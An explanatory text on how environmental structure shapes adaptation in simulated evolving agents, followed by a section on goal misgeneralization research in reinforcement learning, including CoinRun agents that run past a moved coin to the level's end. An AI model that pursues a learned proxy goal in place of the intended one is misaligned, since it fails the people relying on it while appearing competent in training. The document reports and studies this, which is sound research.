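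Stewart Wilson classified environments by what follows from a stimulus and an action. In his easiest class, every stimulus permits some action that brings a reward at once. In the next, only some stimuli do. In the hardest, the present stimulus and action don't determine the next stimulus. Michael Littman classified environments by the simplest agent that could do as well as possible in them. He measured simplicity by how many bits of memory the agent needs and how many rewards it has to look ahead. The delivery robot that had to remember which entrance was open yesterday needs one bit. Peter Todd and Wilson set up experiments in simulated worlds where creatures could evolve different behaviour, but they did not measure the worlds' structure.

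In Fletcher and colleagues' model, food lies on a grid of 128 by 128 sites whose opposite edges join. An agent senses the food at its own site and the four next to it, and can distinguish four levels at each, which gives 1,024 sensory conditions. Its genes are a table that assigns each condition a jump of up to 15 sites in one of eight directions. At each step the agent senses, jumps, eats what it finds and is then moved to a random site. An agent that runs out of food dies, and one that stores enough has a child with a slightly altered table.

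Every version of this world had about the same total food, and only the arrangement differed. The food was spread evenly in some versions, randomly in others, and in the rest it rose and fell in waves of different widths. The researchers measured a population's adaptation by how much larger it grew than a population of agents that jumped at random.

Populations adapted much better in some of these worlds than in others, and the existing classifications did not help predict which. All the worlds belong to Littman's simplest class, because a random move follows every jump and an agent therefore gains nothing from memory or from thinking more than one reward ahead. All except the level world belong to Wilson's hardest class, because agents sometimes collide and land somewhere unexpected. Littman's scheme correctly describes what an ideal agent would need, but it does not predict how well a population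 of imperfect agents will do.

Fletcher and colleagues expected populations to adapt best in worlds with a moderate variety of sensory conditions, because too little variety would leave nothing to learn and too much would be overwhelming. The results did not show this pattern. The researchers concluded that it also mattered whether the information was unambiguous and worth having.

Two years later, Fletcher, Bedau and Zwick (1998), in *Effect of Environmental Structure on Evolutionary Adaptation*, added a second measure. The first, H, which is unrelated to Simon's H, is the variety of conditions that agents can detect, in bits. The second, U*, is how much more food per step a perfectly adapted agent would get than one that jumped at random. A researcher can calculate both before running the simulation. Dividing U* by H gives the benefit of perfect adaptation per bit of information the agents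 must adapt to.

| Arrangement of food | H | U* | U*/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wide wave in each direction | 2.65 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| Random | 9.95 | About 85 | About 8.5 |
| 34 waves one way and 42 the other | 7.09 | 119.1 | 16.8 |
| 4 waves in each direction | 3.99 | 73.3 | 18.4 |
| 64 waves in each direction | 2.00 | 127.3 | 63.7 |

The top row shows why a simple arrangement can be hard to exploit. With a single wide wave, the food peaks at position 32 along one axis. An agent at position 5 should jump right and an agent at position 60 should jump left, but both sense the same flat patch of food. Because their genes allow only one response to that patch, even a perfectly adapted agent will often jump the wrong way. With 64 narrow waves, an agent always has a peak within reach and can tell where the peak is.

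Across 70 environments, neither H nor U* predicted the growth in population well by itself, but their ratio did much better. A straight line through all the data accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in growth, and a line through only the environments with a ratio below 30 accounted for 84 per cent. Above 30, growth levelled off at about two and a half times the size of the random population.

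The researchers could calculate H and U* in advance, so these quantities measure the environment and do not just redescribe the outcome. But they chose the ratio, the straight line and the cut-off at 30 after seeing the results, and they report that other formulas also fitted fairly well. They did not test whether the same line held for a new set of environments. The 84 per cent therefore measures how well the formula describes these 70 environments, and it would probably be somewhat lower for new ones.

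The result depends on how success is measured. When the researchers measured the fraction of the ideal benefit that agents achieved, instead of growth, the ratio predicted success much less well. H alone predicted it better when they excluded worlds with very little to gain and worlds with very little variety. In the low-variety worlds, agents got 60 to 80 per cent of the ideal however easy the task was. Mutations kept spoiling good tables, and crowding sent agents to sites they had not aimed for.

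Both H and U* also depend on the agents, as Fletcher and colleagues point out. If the agents could distinguish eight levels of food, H would usually be higher for the same grid, and U* might be too, because some ambiguous patches would no longer look alike. The measures describe what the arrangement of food offers to agents with particular senses and reach, much as Gibson described surfaces by what they offer to animals of a certain size.

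The simulated worlds are extremely simple. Food reappears as soon as an agent eats it, agents can't change the arrangement, and no behaviour lasts longer than one jump. Explaining earthworms or beavers would require a different theory, because H and U* would change as the animals worked.

### A coin that was always in the same place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues studied trained agents that relied on a regularity the task didn't require. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The computer generates each level, so an agent can train on many layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

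After training, the agents were good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still jumped over obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same behaviour and the same reward, so nobody could tell which of the two an agent had learned, even from a perfect record. The behaviour of the two robots on the plain grey carpet was ambiguous in the same way, and in both cases the ambiguity showed only when the environment changed.

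The same thing happened in other games. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze still tended to go there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, agents used keys to open chests, and only the chests brought a reward. They trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, they kept collecting keys they could not use.

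Someone who knew that the coin was always at the end of CoinRun's training levels could have predicted that agents might fail when it was elsewhere. They could not have predicted from the levels alone that the agents would head for the end rather than look for the coin, because both strategies worked in training. Which one the agents learned depended on which was easier for this kind of network to learn. Knowledge of the environment therefore limits the possible explanations of an agent's success, but sometimes leaves more than one.

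Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in just a few per cent of levels, and these agents missed it much less often. Nothing else in the game changed, so this is good evidence that the coin's fixed position caused the failure.

Later work complicated the idea that such an agent has simply learned the wrong goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Alexander Turner and colleagues examined one of the maze networks and found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. They could partly steer the agent by altering these channels. The network pursued more than one goal, depending on the situation, so watching it walk to the corner a few times would have given an incomplete picture of what it had learned.

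In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied ways to train agents without relying on someone to notice the regularity. Ordinary training samples levels at random, so an agent that goes to the wrong place in one level out of a thousand loses very little reward. The methods they studied look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, and train it more on those. They proved that training an agent to keep its worst shortfall small rules out this kind of mistake, which training for a good average allows. In simple grid worlds, the methods available in practice were more robust than random sampling, although they did not always find the policy that the proof describes.

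This makes it less important to know in advance which regularity an agent will rely on. But the method can only search levels that the program can generate. If the program always puts the coin at the end, going to the end is never a mistake, and someone has to realise that the coin could be elsewhere.
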